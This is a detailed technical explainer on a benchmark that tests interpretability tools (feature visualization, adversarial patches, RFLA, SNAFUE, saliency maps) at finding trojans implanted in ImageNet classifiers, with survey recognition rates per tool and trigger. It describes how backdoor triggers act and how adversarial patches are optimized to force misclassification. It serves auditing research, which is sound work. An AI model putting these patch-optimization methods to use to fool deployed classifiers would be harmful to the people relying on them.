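Casper and colleagues ran each parameterization on two kinds of response, which gives the four versions. The simpler one is the logit of the target class. The other is the activation of neurons inside the network, which they visualized in the hope that one of them responds to the trigger. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer, so they visualized only the ten with the largest effect on the target logit. To measure each neuron's effect, they passed validation images through the network, doubled that neuron's activation, and averaged the increase in the logit.

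Only a weighted sum lies between this layer and the logits, so one can work out exactly what the rule selects. Doubling φⱼ(x), the activation of neuron j on image x, adds wₜⱼ φⱼ(x) to the target logit. The average increase is therefore

wₜⱼ · (average of φⱼ over the validation images)

or the neuron's weight for the target class times its usual activation. This works against a neuron that responds only to a rare trigger. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on photographs with forks and 0 on all others, and that forks appear in one validation image in 1,500. Its average activation is about 0.007. A neuron with the same weight and an activation of 0.5 on every image would score 75 times as high, although it has nothing to do with forks. If the images all contained forks, the rule would favour the fork neuron, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have such a set.

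Casper and colleagues give different reasons for the poor results with inner neurons. Networks usually recognize a feature through a pattern across many neurons, and visualizing ten separate neurons shows much that is irrelevant to the trojan. *Feature Visualization* gives an example of the first problem, a neuron that responds to cats' faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. A picture of such a neuron would be hard to interpret even if the selection rule had picked it for a good reason.

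### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch has to work inside photographs, as a trojan's trigger does. The method comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, and Casper and colleagues added a penalty on total variation:

maximize over p:  average over x, l and τ of log P(t | A(p, x, l, τ)) − λ · TV(p)

The function A transforms the patch p by τ, for instance by rotating or resizing it, and pastes it into photograph x at location l. P(t | ·) is the probability the classifier gives to the target class, and TV(p) is the total variation, which is low for smooth patches. The patch starts as random noise. At each step, the program samples new photographs, positions and transformations, and changes the patch in the direction that most improves the objective on average.

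Neural Cleanse also averages over photographs, but its mask and pattern stay in a fixed position, so its trigger can exploit a single alignment with the pixel grid. A patch has to work wherever it is placed, as the benchmark's own patch triggers do. This requirement and the smoothness penalty should together produce larger, more coherent shapes. However, a patch cannot change the style of the whole image, and the smoothness penalty discourages thin or finely textured objects.

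Brown and colleagues put a printed adversarial patch beside a banana on a table, and a network's label for the photograph changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches into random ImageNet photographs, testing each size on 400 of them. The optimized patches fooled the networks far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. The researchers suggest that a classifier, which must give one label to a scene with several objects, learns to label the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient than any real object.

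This result is good for an attacker but gives an auditor reason to worry. If an optimized patch activates the toaster class more strongly than a real toaster does, it may also have a stronger effect than a real trigger. Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch with a tie-dye pattern and a peace-sign outline, and it kept much of its power. Patches that look very different can therefore have nearly the same effect, so an auditor can't tell from the effect which look corresponds to something implanted.

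### Forks and cicadas

With the fork trojan, the classifier can use either cicadas or forks as evidence for the target class, "cicada", because forks appear in about 40% of the training images with that label. A tool aimed at "cicada" can therefore raise the class score with features of either one, and none of the objectives described here includes a term that favors fork features.

Trigger inversion searches for a small region that makes the classifier label nearly every photograph a cicada. Real forks succeed only 30.8% of the time, far short of the 99% target in Neural Cleanse, so a search with that target would probably keep changing a fork until it worked more often, by exaggerating it, adding parts of a cicada or replacing it with static. Penalties on edges also discourage thin objects. Four tines, each 4 pixels wide and 40 long, cover the same area as a square about 25 pixels on a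 side, but their outline is three and a half times as long. TABOR's term s(m) penalizes a sharp-edged mask in proportion to the length of its outline. The total variation penalty has much the same effect on a fork of one colour on a plain patch.

Feature visualization of the target logit has no such size limit, but ordinary cicada features are likely to be the main thing competing with the trigger to appear in the image. Zhu and Cangelosi visualized class logits in four ordinary networks, including a relative of ResNet-50, and got the red and black spots of ladybugs, the orange wings of monarch butterflies and the clustered texture of pineapples. A trojaned network presumably has similar features for cicadas, since it must still recognize them.

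A rough calculation suggests why the fork might lose completely instead of sharing the picture. ResNet-50 divides a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid of positions near the end of its processing and averages the activations over them. The target logit is then, apart from a constant, the average of 49 local contributions:

zₜ = bₜ + (1/49) Σₚ vₚ

Suppose that a position showing part of a cicada contributes 20 and one showing part of a fork contributes 15 (the numbers are invented). An even mixture of the two averages 17.5, and an image full of cicadas averages 20, so the search can raise the average by replacing every fork with more cicada, even though forks are also strong evidence. In a real network the positions overlap and affect one another, so the outcome may be less extreme. Still, *Feature Visualization* reports that optimization generally gives only one strongly positive example, even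 when a feature responds to several different things. Its remedy is to optimize several images together and reward differences between them, but this can also produce unnatural differences.

Visualizing inner neurons avoids making forks compete directly with cicadas to raise the cicada logit, but the selection rule favors neurons with a high average activation. Cicadas are only one class in a thousand, so a neuron specific to cicadas also has a low average activation. The ten visualizations may therefore show common features that count slightly towards "cicada", perhaps foliage or insect legs, rather than cicadas or forks.

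An adversarial patch must also outweigh the rest of the photograph. Its objective includes the log-probability of the target class, which falls when the patch raises the logits of other classes. If the network still associates forks with food after the fine-tuning, a fork could raise the logits of both "cicada" and some food classes, which would cancel part of its effect. Cicada features similarly raise the logits of other insects, so it is hard to predict whether the search would favor them or a fork. The search can also combine the two into something with tines and wings that a person would not call a fork.

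Keeping only the ten best-scoring images out of 100 could make any such competition more one-sided. If five runs ended in a recognizable fork but the cicadas scored slightly higher, participants would never have seen a fork.

All of this is inferred from the objectives, since Casper and colleagues did not measure how often cicada features displaced the fork. They did see a related problem in a tool that searches natural photographs. It sometimes returned images resembling the target class instead of new features. The displacement also seems to be partial in some cases, since Casper thought the grey stripes in the fork images looked like tines. One could test the explanation directly by starting the same search once from a photograph of a fork and once from a photograph of a cicada, then comparing the final scores. If the cicada scored higher, the search would be working as designed and the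 objective would be at fault. If the fork scored higher but searches from noise rarely reached it, more runs or better starting images might be enough.

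## Optimizing through an image generator and searching natural images

The other three tools in the benchmark rely on an image generator trained on photographs. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen use one to make adversarial patches. SNAFUE also makes such patches, but uses them only to find real photographs that affect the classifier in a similar way.

### Perturbing the generator

The generator is BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers and a class label into an image. It learned to do this from ImageNet photographs by training against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell generated images from real ones. BigGAN transforms its input through a series of blocks, and the activations that pass between blocks are called latents.

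Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, searched for adversarial patches by changing the latents instead of the pixels. They call the results feature-level because a person can describe what the patch shows, and robust because it works across many photographs and viewing conditions. The generator's own weights stay fixed. The search adds a perturbation δ to the latents after one of the blocks, and the remaining blocks turn the result into a patch p(δ). The objective is

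minimize over δ:  average over x, l and τ of ℓ(f(A(p(δ), x, l, τ)), t) + R(p(δ))

where A again transforms the patch by τ and pastes it into photograph x at location l, ℓ is the classification loss for the target class t, and R is a penalty on the patch. At each step, the program generates the patch, varies its colours, blurs it, adds noise, rotates it and changes its perspective. It then pastes the patch at random places in random photographs, covering a sixteenth of each, and passes the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to δ. Small changes to BigGAN's input improved the patches further. The researchers also tried altering a region inside a generated image, but separate patches generally worked best.

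A patch for the green-star trojan only has to contain the star, not the wallet, because the search can use photographs of the source class. The 2021 experiments suggest that using such photographs affects which features the search finds. Patches optimized to make the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured balls, like the lamps of a traffic light, but Casper and colleagues found little sign of such features when they maximized the "fly" output on its own.

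The penalty R always includes total variation. The researchers could add three more terms to disguise the patch as something other than the target class:

R(p) = λ₁ TV(p) + λ₂ ℓ_D(p) + λ₃ H(c(p)) − λ₄ ℓ(c(p), t)

The term ℓ_D is high when the discriminator classifies the patch as fake. H is the entropy of the output of an auxiliary classifier c. It is high when c spreads its probability over many classes, so this term favours patches that look like some particular thing. The last term favours patches that c does not assign to the target class.

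With the fork trojan, this last term would discourage the search from producing a cicada, which the objectives in the previous section didn't do. But if c is the trojaned network, it also classifies a fork as a cicada, so the term penalizes the trigger an auditor is looking for. Using a separate classifier would avoid this problem, provided it doesn't contain the same trojan. In 2021 the researchers used separate classifiers that had been hardened against adversarial manipulation, mainly because this made the patches easier to interpret.

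### What the generator adds and hides

A small step on the latents changes the picture in much the same way as a step in Fourier space, by approximately

ε J Jᵀ g

where g is again the gradient with respect to the pixels, and J, which takes the place of B, contains the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latents. Each column of J shows how one latent changes the whole patch, perhaps by extending a curve or adding fur to a surface. Static is hard to build from such changes, so it grows slowly even if it would affect the classifier. What does grow tends to look like part of an animal or object, which people have words for.

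Casper and colleagues compared the full method with six reduced versions. They made 250 patches with each version and tested every patch on 100 photographs. The version without the generator or the disguise terms, which amounts to the method of Brown and colleagues, was the least effective at fooling the classifier. This is surprising because a search over pixels can in principle reach any patch that the generator can produce. So the generator seems to help the search as well as make the result easier to describe. However, the comparison excluded patches that the classifier assigned to the target class when they were shown alone, which may have removed some of the most effective pixel patches.

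The generator's prior also has drawbacks. A smiley emoji and a green star are drawings, but BigGAN was trained on photographs. Forks and donuts appear in those photographs, but they are not ImageNet classes, so BigGAN was never trained to generate them on request. Changing the latents gives the search more freedom than choosing a class label would, but it does not guarantee a recognizable fork. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits this kind of attack.

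The generator may also make a vague feature look like a definite object. Suppose the classifier responds to grey stripes, and the easiest way for BigGAN to produce them is to draw a radiator. A person would then see a radiator, although the classifier needs only the stripes. Casper and colleagues describe an entry to the later competition in which Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow optimized pixels directly, with only weak restrictions, to avoid such artifacts.

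### Fine-tuning the generator

RFLA-Perturb needs a new search for every patch. Casper and colleagues introduced RFLA-Gen to avoid this. It trains the generator itself to produce adversarial patches:

minimize over θ:  average over z, x, l and τ of ℓ(f(A(G_θ(z), x, l, τ)), t) + R(G_θ(z))

Here θ stands for the generator's weights and z for its random input. The program draws a new z at each step, pastes the resulting patch into photographs and adjusts the weights. After training, every new z gives another patch with almost no further computation. The researchers value this because it lets them produce and screen many patches quickly. They also found that the patches look different from those of RFLA-Perturb. RFLA-Gen2, an entry in the 2024 competition, develops the method further.

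The objective has two weaknesses that affect the perturbation method less or not at all. First, the classification loss does not reward variety. If one patch works best, the generator can lower its loss by producing nearly the same patch for every z, so a hundred samples may contain little more information than one. The perturbation method runs separate searches from different starting points, which may end in different places. Second, fine-tuning changes the weights the generator learned from photographs. With enough training, the patches could drift away from natural images, and only the penalty R and the generator's original training work against this.

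### How SNAFUE works

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) presents Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE). The method automates the copy/paste attack, in which someone pastes one natural image into another so that a classifier gives a chosen wrong label. In the 2021 work, the researchers did this by hand, looking at synthetic patches, guessing what natural object they resembled and trying pictures of that object. SNAFUE uses a search in place of the guess.

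The search begins with 30 synthetic patches, which the program makes by perturbing BigGAN. It keeps the ten that best fool the classifier. An auxiliary classifier steers the patches away from the target class. The researchers dropped the terms that reward realism because no one has to look at these patches.

The candidates are 265,457 natural images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They need no labels and come from ImageNet's validation set (50,000), the smaller, related TinyImageNet (100,000), the OpenSurfaces catalogue of materials and textures (57,500), and the rest of the Broden collection (37,953). These counts add up to about 20,000 fewer than the stated total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

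The program then passes all the candidates and the ten synthetic patches through the network under audit and records the activations in its second-to-last layer as each image's embedding. For a ResNet-50, an embedding consists of 2,048 nonnegative numbers. Images with similar embeddings are similar inputs to the network's final layer, even if they look different to a person. The program can reuse the candidates' embeddings for every target class.

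Before comparing embeddings, the program weights those of the synthetic patches. Let vᵢⱼ be the activation of neuron j for patch i, μⱼ the neuron's mean over the ten patches and sⱼ its standard deviation. The first weight is

wⱼ = max(0, 1 − sⱼ/μⱼ)

with a tiny constant added to μⱼ to prevent division by zero. It reduces the influence of neurons whose activation varies a lot from patch to patch. The second weight concerns the patches:

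hᵢ = (dᵢ − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

where dᵢ is the average increase in the target class's probability when the program pastes in patch i, with negative values set to zero. It is meant to give more influence to patches that work well. The weighted embedding of patch i has the entries hᵢ wⱼ vᵢⱼ.

Next, the program computes the cosine similarity between each candidate's embedding and each weighted patch embedding. It excludes candidates for which the target is among the network's ten most probable classes, then takes the 300 that are closest to any of the patches. It pastes each of these at random locations in 50 validation photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

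This last step takes 15,000 classifications. Testing every candidate this way would take about 13 million for each attack. Making the synthetic patches takes most of the running time. Each patch requires 64 batches of 32 insertions, with a gradient computed for each batch, so 30 patches require 61,440 insertions.

### A small example of the weighting

Suppose there are only three synthetic patches and three neurons, and the neurons respond to parallel lines, foliage and shiny metal. The numbers are invented.

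| Synthetic patch | Lines | Foliage | Metal | Increase in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The lines neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The foliage neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so its weight is 0. The metal neuron doesn't vary and gets a weight of 1. The patch weights are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. The weighted embeddings are therefore

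A: (3, 0, 2)  B: (0, 0, 0)  C: (1.125, 0, 1)

Suppose there are two candidates, a photograph of a fork with the embedding (3, 1, 2) and one of an overgrown fence with the embedding (3, 4, 1). Without weighting, the fork's highest similarity to a patch is 0.96 and the fence's is 0.92, because the fence resembles patch B. With weighting, the fork stays at 0.96 (13/√(14 · 13), from patch A) and the fence drops to 0.60 (11/√(26 · 13), also from A), because the foliage appeared in only one patch and the search now treats it as irrelevant.

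Nearly all of this change comes from w. With w alone, the fence's similarity would have fallen to 0.61. The patch weights h have much less effect than intended, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. For example, halving every entry of C leaves its similarity to the fork at 0.95. As the formulas stand, h sets the weakest patch to zero and treats the others equally. To favour strong patches, the program would have to multiply each similarity by hᵢ after computing it.

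A limitation of w is that a feature can be consistent across patches without being responsible for fooling the classifier. The metal neuron gets full weight because its activation is the same for all three patches, but a neuron that responded to some texture BigGAN puts into every image would also get full weight.

### Where SNAFUE fails

Casper and colleagues list five ways SNAFUE can fail. The simplest is that the candidate images may not include the feature. SNAFUE can combine objects in ways that no photograph shows, such as a cat on an envelope, but it can't produce an object that is missing from its collection.

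SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is among its candidate images. The researchers added the four patch triggers, including the smiley emoji and the green star, to the candidates and ran the search again. Even with the correct target class, SNAFUE included the right trigger in its ten images in only two of the four cases.

The other two triggers were probably never among the 300 screened candidates. The triggers all work on at least 92% of images, so any that were screened should have had a good chance of reaching the top ten. The search may have missed these two because the synthetic patches had different embeddings from the triggers. Quite different patches can fool the same classifier.

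Another possible explanation is the filter for target-class images, which excludes any candidate if the trojaned network ranks the target class among its top ten. If a smiley emoji on its own makes this network output "bullfrog", the filter removes the smiley as if it were a picture of a frog. The green star should pass, because it has this effect only alongside a wallet. If this explanation is right, SNAFUE should have missed the two universal patch triggers, the smiley and the clownfish, and found the class-universal ones, the green star and the strawberry. One could check this, and could also apply the filter with a clean reference model, which would still recognize frogs but should not associate a smiley with them. The filter can't have removed everything useful, though, since most participants identified the fork, apple and sandwich triggers from SNAFUE's images.

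The third failure is the opposite, where target-class features get past the filter. When the researchers tried to make an ordinary network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. These pictures cause the intended mislabeling, but they reveal nothing surprising about the network.

In the remaining two cases, SNAFUE finds effective images that a person can't interpret. In one, the ten images have no obvious similarity, as in an attack meant to make the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies. In the other, the images have so many similarities that a person can't tell which ones matter. The researchers had this problem with an attack from "redbone" to "vizsla", two breeds of dog, where several of the images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass.

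Making more synthetic patches doesn't seem to help much. Casper and colleagues varied the number from 4 to 64 and found that the resulting natural images worked about equally well, probably because the synthetic patches were redundant. SNAFUE can therefore run with less compute, but ten patches may all lead to the same weakness while others go unnoticed. Screening more than 300 natural candidates did produce more effective images.

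### Visible features and hidden patterns

When a synthetic patch looks like a fork and makes the classifier output "cicada", the fork might be incidental. The optimization favours anything that raises the target class's score, so the effect might come from a texture or arrangement of colours that a person overlooks. An auditor who concluded that the classifier associates forks with cicadas would then be wrong, however clearly the patch resembled a fork.

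Some evidence supports this worry. Casper and colleagues shrank real images of the target class to the size of a patch and pasted them into photographs. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was only 0.0024. When they printed ten synthetic patches and photographed them beside everyday objects, the average was 0.312. These were the best ten of a hundred, so a typical patch would do worse, but they clearly contained something that ordinary pictures of the class lack. That could be a hidden pattern or an exaggerated version of a visible feature.

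The printing test rules out patterns so fine that a printer or camera would destroy them, and the blur and noise used in training should also discourage these. Coarser patterns could survive both. In one case, a patch designed to make the classifier output "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the classifier labelled it a crane when it filled the image. Its colouring and markings also resembled a pufferfish's. The researchers suspect that the crane's finer details fade when the patch shrinks to its normal size, leaving the pufferfish-like parts more prominent. A person looking at the enlarged patch could therefore name the wrong feature even though the right one is visible.

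Researchers can test an interpretation with natural images. The coloured balls in the bee patches suggested that something like a traffic light might turn a bee into a fly. When the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". Nobody had optimized the traffic light to fool this classifier, so it can't contain a pattern created for that purpose. However, the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural images for this attack, and illustrated it with the six bee photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen image worked best, so the test shows that a traffic light can have this effect but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

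When Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary classifier with unrelated source and target classes, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but their natural counterparts usually did not. The synthetic patches may work partly because of something the natural ones lack, or SNAFUE may have picked the wrong counterparts. The researchers leave open whether the problem is their search or copy/paste attacks in general.

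For the fork trojan, if pasting ordinary forks into images repeatedly produced "cicada", that would be strong evidence that the classifier associates forks with that label. A failed test would not rule out this association, because even photographs that naturally contain a fork trigger the trojan less than a third of the time.

SNAFUE's images don't fully settle the matter either. Choosing the best ten of 300 by their effect favours photographs that happen to contain some helpful pattern, whatever their subject. Ten photographs of forks are more convincing than one, but they might also share a metallic shine or a row of parallel lines. In a stricter test, after the person has named the feature, the auditor would collect new photographs of forks without checking their effect first, along with photographs of combs and steel spoons, and paste them all into the same scenes. If the forks produced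 "cicada" clearly more often than the combs and spoons, neither parallel lines nor shiny metal alone would explain the result.

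## How often people identified the trojans from each method's images

With every tool, people picked the wrong trigger more often than the right one. The best tool, RFLA-Perturb, averaged 47% over the 12 trojans, and the survey that combined all nine tools averaged 49%. Casper and colleagues published a rate for every pairing of tool and trojan. Averaging those rates by type of trigger gives the following, where guessing would give 12.5%:

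| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| CPPN, target logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, target logit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
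| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The style trojans are the main reason no tool reached 50%. Without them, the average identification rates are 65% for RFLA-Perturb, 56% for RFLA-Gen, and 53% for both SNAFUE and the CPPN images of the target logit.

A trojan's strength poorly predicted how easily people could find it. People recognized the triggers of the weak natural-feature trojans most often and those of the much stronger style trojans hardly ever. This comparison is only approximate because the survey questions differed between trojan types.

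The individual rates vary far more than the averages (all figures are percentages):

| Trigger | TABOR | Fourier, inner | Fourier, target | CPPN, inner | CPPN, target | Adv. patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 12 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 15 | 24 | 19 | 64 | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
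| Green star | 4 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 47 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| Jaguar | 28 | 30 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin | 32 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans | 45 | 26 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Fork | 1 | 6 | 10 | 39 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
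| Apple | 8 | 6 | 4 | 47 | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Sandwich | 12 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Donut | 13 | 7 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |

RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen are closely related tools that both make patches with BigGAN, but 98% of people picked the fork from one tool's images and 1% from the other's. RFLA-Perturb's average across the 12 trojans is 6 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 13 points if we treat the trojans as a sample.

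Casper and colleagues see no compelling evidence that the lowest-ranked methods, TABOR and the two Fourier versions, succeeded. TABOR's 18% is more than five standard errors above chance if the choice of participants is the only source of random variation. But if the noise in its images happened to steer guesses towards some of the correct options, that score may not be evidence of success.

### Priors, target classes and inner neurons

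The researchers attribute much of the difference between tools to the tools' priors. In a 2023 AXRP interview, Casper said that methods better at finding trojans usually have better priors, and that starting from a pretrained generator usually works much better than synthesizing a feature from scratch.

The Fourier and CPPN methods compared here both produce images that maximize the target logit, but they parameterize the image differently. On average, people identified the trojans 12% of the time from the Fourier images and 37% of the time from the CPPN images. This is good evidence that the parameterization matters, though it doesn't show which property of the CPPN helps.

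In the other comparison, people identified the trojans 30% of the time from ordinary adversarial patches and 47% of the time from RFLA-Perturb, which optimizes patches through BigGAN. Almost all of the gain comes from the natural-feature trojans, where the average rises from 25% to 80%. This fits the explanation, since a generator trained on photographs should help most with triggers that appear in photographs.

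The patch trojans fit it less well. Recognition rose by 36 points for the smiley and 39 for the clownfish, but fell by 26 for the green star and 39 for the strawberry. The smiley is a drawing, unlike BigGAN's training images, while "strawberry" is one of the ImageNet classes BigGAN learned to generate. The rates rose for the two universal triggers and fell for the two class-universal ones, so the generator may be less useful when a trigger works on only one source class. With only two triggers of each kind, this could be a coincidence.

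The benchmark may also favour strong priors because its triggers are familiar objects. Casper told Filan that a more restricted method is less able to reveal how a model behaves on anomalous inputs, and that a generator might not be much better for finding failures on such inputs than the dataset it was trained on. The generator-based tools could be at a disadvantage with a trigger unlike anything in BigGAN's training data.

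People picked the fork 83% of the time from CPPN images of the target logit, "cicada", and 90% from adversarial patches. Cicada features therefore don't seem to have completely displaced the fork, which was a worry with tools aimed at "cicada". However, people might also have picked the fork because an insect's thin legs look more like a fork than like a refrigerator or a bowl. People identified the green star from CPPN images 73% of the time, which is surprising because the tool had no photographs of wallets to work on.

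They failed on the strawberry (1%) and the donut (4%), where features of the target class may have crowded out the trigger. Casper and colleagues' report on the later competition describes an entry by Tagade and Rumbelow, who found that maximizing the logit tended to hide trojans behind stronger natural features. One could test this explanation by checking whether the failed 2023 images show geese and spoonbills, the target classes.

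The rates weaken one possible explanation for SNAFUE's failures, that its filter for target-class images removes universal triggers. From SNAFUE's images, 67% of people identified the clownfish, which is a universal trigger, and only 4% identified the green star, which isn't. The explanation could still hold for exact copies of a trigger, since an ordinary photograph of a clownfish may activate the trojan too weakly for the filter to exclude it.

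People identified trojans less often from CPPN images of inner neurons than from CPPN images of the target logit, averaging 24% and 37% respectively. They performed at chance with both kinds of Fourier images, so those results can't show a difference. The researchers attribute the weaker inner-neuron results to visualizing neurons one at a time, which is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

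The selection rule's bias against neurons that respond to a rare trigger could also be responsible, as could the runs that produced only grey images. One could separate the causes by using images that contain the trigger to choose the neurons, and by repeating the failed runs. If people still did badly, the more likely problem would be showing neurons one at a time.

### Style trojans

Across all nine tools, people picked the right style 14% of the time, barely above chance. No tool did well on all four styles. The highest rates were 45% for jellybeans with TABOR, 43% for elephant skin with RFLA-Gen and 35% for the jaguar with Fourier images of the target logit.

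In the combined survey, people saw the same images alongside those from the other tools, and the rates for these three styles fell to 7%, 4% and 12%. This drop is weak evidence that the high rates were accidental, because images that clearly showed jellybeans might have stood out. It isn't conclusive, because recognition of the donut also fell, from 86% with RFLA-Gen to 45%.

None of the ten surveys tested whether people could recognize the styles in actual photographs, so the highest achievable score on the style trojans is unknown. A survey could show people actual photographs in the jellybean style and ask the same multiple-choice question. If nearly everyone picked jellybeans, that would mean the tools had failed to reproduce the style, but if many people did not, even a perfect reconstruction would get a low score.

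### Combining the tools

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should build a toolbox instead of looking for a single "silver bullet", because each tool has its own prior and it is hard to predict which trojans a tool will miss.

The combined survey is weaker evidence for this than its first place suggests. It beat RFLA-Perturb by 1.3 percentage points, which the researchers say is not statistically significant. The choice of participants alone gives that lead a standard error of about 1.5 points. The combination did better than RFLA-Perturb on six trojans and worse on the other six. On each of the 12, at least one tool did better alone than all nine did together.

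Showing participants ten images from each of nine tools gave them more variety, but also 90 images to consider instead of ten. Nobody saw 90 images from RFLA-Perturb alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A third of the images came from TABOR and the Fourier versions, and these may have distracted people from the useful ones.

The case for using several tools together looks stronger when we consider what each one adds. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, at least one tool had a recognition rate of 69% or more. Two tools, RFLA-Gen and CPPN images of the target logit, are enough to reach that level on all eight, though neither is the best on average. RFLA-Gen failed on the clownfish, green star and fork, and CPPN images failed on the strawberry, sandwich and donut, but the other tool worked in each case. But it is easy to pick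 such a pair after seeing the results, and this one might do worse on new trojans.

Choosing the best tool for each of the 12 trojans would give an average identification rate of 72%, but an auditor couldn't do this without already knowing the answers. Agreement among viewers isn't a reliable way to choose a tool, because people also converged on a wrong answer, "bowl", when they saw RFLA-Gen's images for the fork trojan.

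Testing each suggestion on the model with new photographs would be better. Wrong suggestions would then take some time to rule out but do less harm, and success would depend on whether any tool suggested the right trigger. The combined survey did not measure this, because its participants gave one answer per trojan and couldn't check it.

Casper acknowledged to Filan that having too many tools, without knowing which are likely to succeed, makes safety work more expensive. The 2023 results give a reason to leave out TABOR and the Fourier versions, at least for triggers like these, since they were the best tools only on two style trojans and may have succeeded there by accident.

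### CLIP's answers

CLIP's average confidence in the correct option ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 across the nine tools, where chance is 0.125. The overall average was 0.13, while people picked the correct option 29% of the time.

CLIP was scored by its confidence and people by their share of correct answers, but the fork results show that this difference can't explain the whole gap between them. CLIP's mean confidence in "fork" was 0.05 or less for every tool. With eight options, the top-ranked one must have a confidence of at least 0.125, so CLIP could have ranked "fork" first for at most four of any tool's ten images. Yet 98% of people picked it from RFLA-Perturb's images. For the smiley, CLIP's highest mean confidence with any tool was 0.15, while people's highest recognition rate was 97%.

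CLIP did much better on some other triggers, with confidences of up to 0.90 for the clownfish and 0.95 for the sandwich. Its failures therefore depend on the trigger, which is a problem for automated scoring. A researcher who used CLIP to choose between tools could discard images in which nearly everyone sees a fork. CLIP might still help pick promising images to show people, if its high scores reliably coincided with high recognition rates on new trojans.

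The researchers also tried to automate describing SNAFUE's images in a separate test on a network without implanted trojans. BLIP, a captioning model, described each of ten images, and ChatGPT summarized what the captions had in common. This is closer to an auditor's task than the survey is, because the models had no list of options to choose from.

The summaries correctly named cats and children. But the summary for images that shared black and white colouring mentioned only birds, and the one for images that shared parallel lines reported no clear theme. The captions seem to have included the objects but left out the colours and patterns that affected the classifier. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better at both tasks.

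### Saliency methods on images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues tested the 16 saliency methods on 100 images from outside the target class, each with a patch trigger. They used two networks, a ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-19, both with the same patch trojans. Ten of the methods use gradients. The other six change or remove parts of the input and record the effect on the output.

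Each method produced a heatmap with a value aᵢ between −1 and 1 for every pixel. The researchers compared it with a mask m that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, using the Pearson correlation:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²)

where ā and m̄ are the averages over all pixels. A value of 1 means the heatmap separates the patch from the rest of the image perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. They scored the edge detector's outlines in the same way.

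Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others did modestly better than the detector on average: plain gradient saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling. Occlusion covers one region at a time, which should suit a compact patch, but Casper and colleagues warn that it struggles with very small features, large features and sets of features, so its success may not carry over to other faults. They know of no earlier debugging test of saliency methods that included occlusion.

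How well the other methods did depends partly on the measure. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), used the average distance between the heatmap and the mask. By that measure, most methods usually did better than the edge detector but almost always did worse than a blank heatmap. Occlusion was again the exception and often did better than the blank heatmap.

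The two measures can differ greatly. For example, a heatmap with the value 1 on the whole patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a correlation of 1 with the mask, the best possible. But the patch covers only 8% of the image, so the faint background gives the heatmap an average distance of 0.092, which is worse than the 0.082 of a blank heatmap.

Neither measure shows whether a person would find the trigger. If a heatmap marked only the smiley's eyes and mouth, say a quarter of the patch's area, its correlation would be 0.48, but a person would still know where to look. The researchers similarly point out that a heatmap needn't cover the whole trigger to be informative.

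These correlations can't be compared with the recognition rates, because a correlation measures how well a heatmap covers a known area, while a recognition rate measures how many people name an unknown object. The heatmap experiment covered only patch trojans, and nobody looked at the heatmaps. Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis tools "do more with less", and Casper likewise considers them more effective for diagnosis when no suitable data are available. The tools do need less, since they work without images of the trigger, but the experiments don't measure how much more they do.

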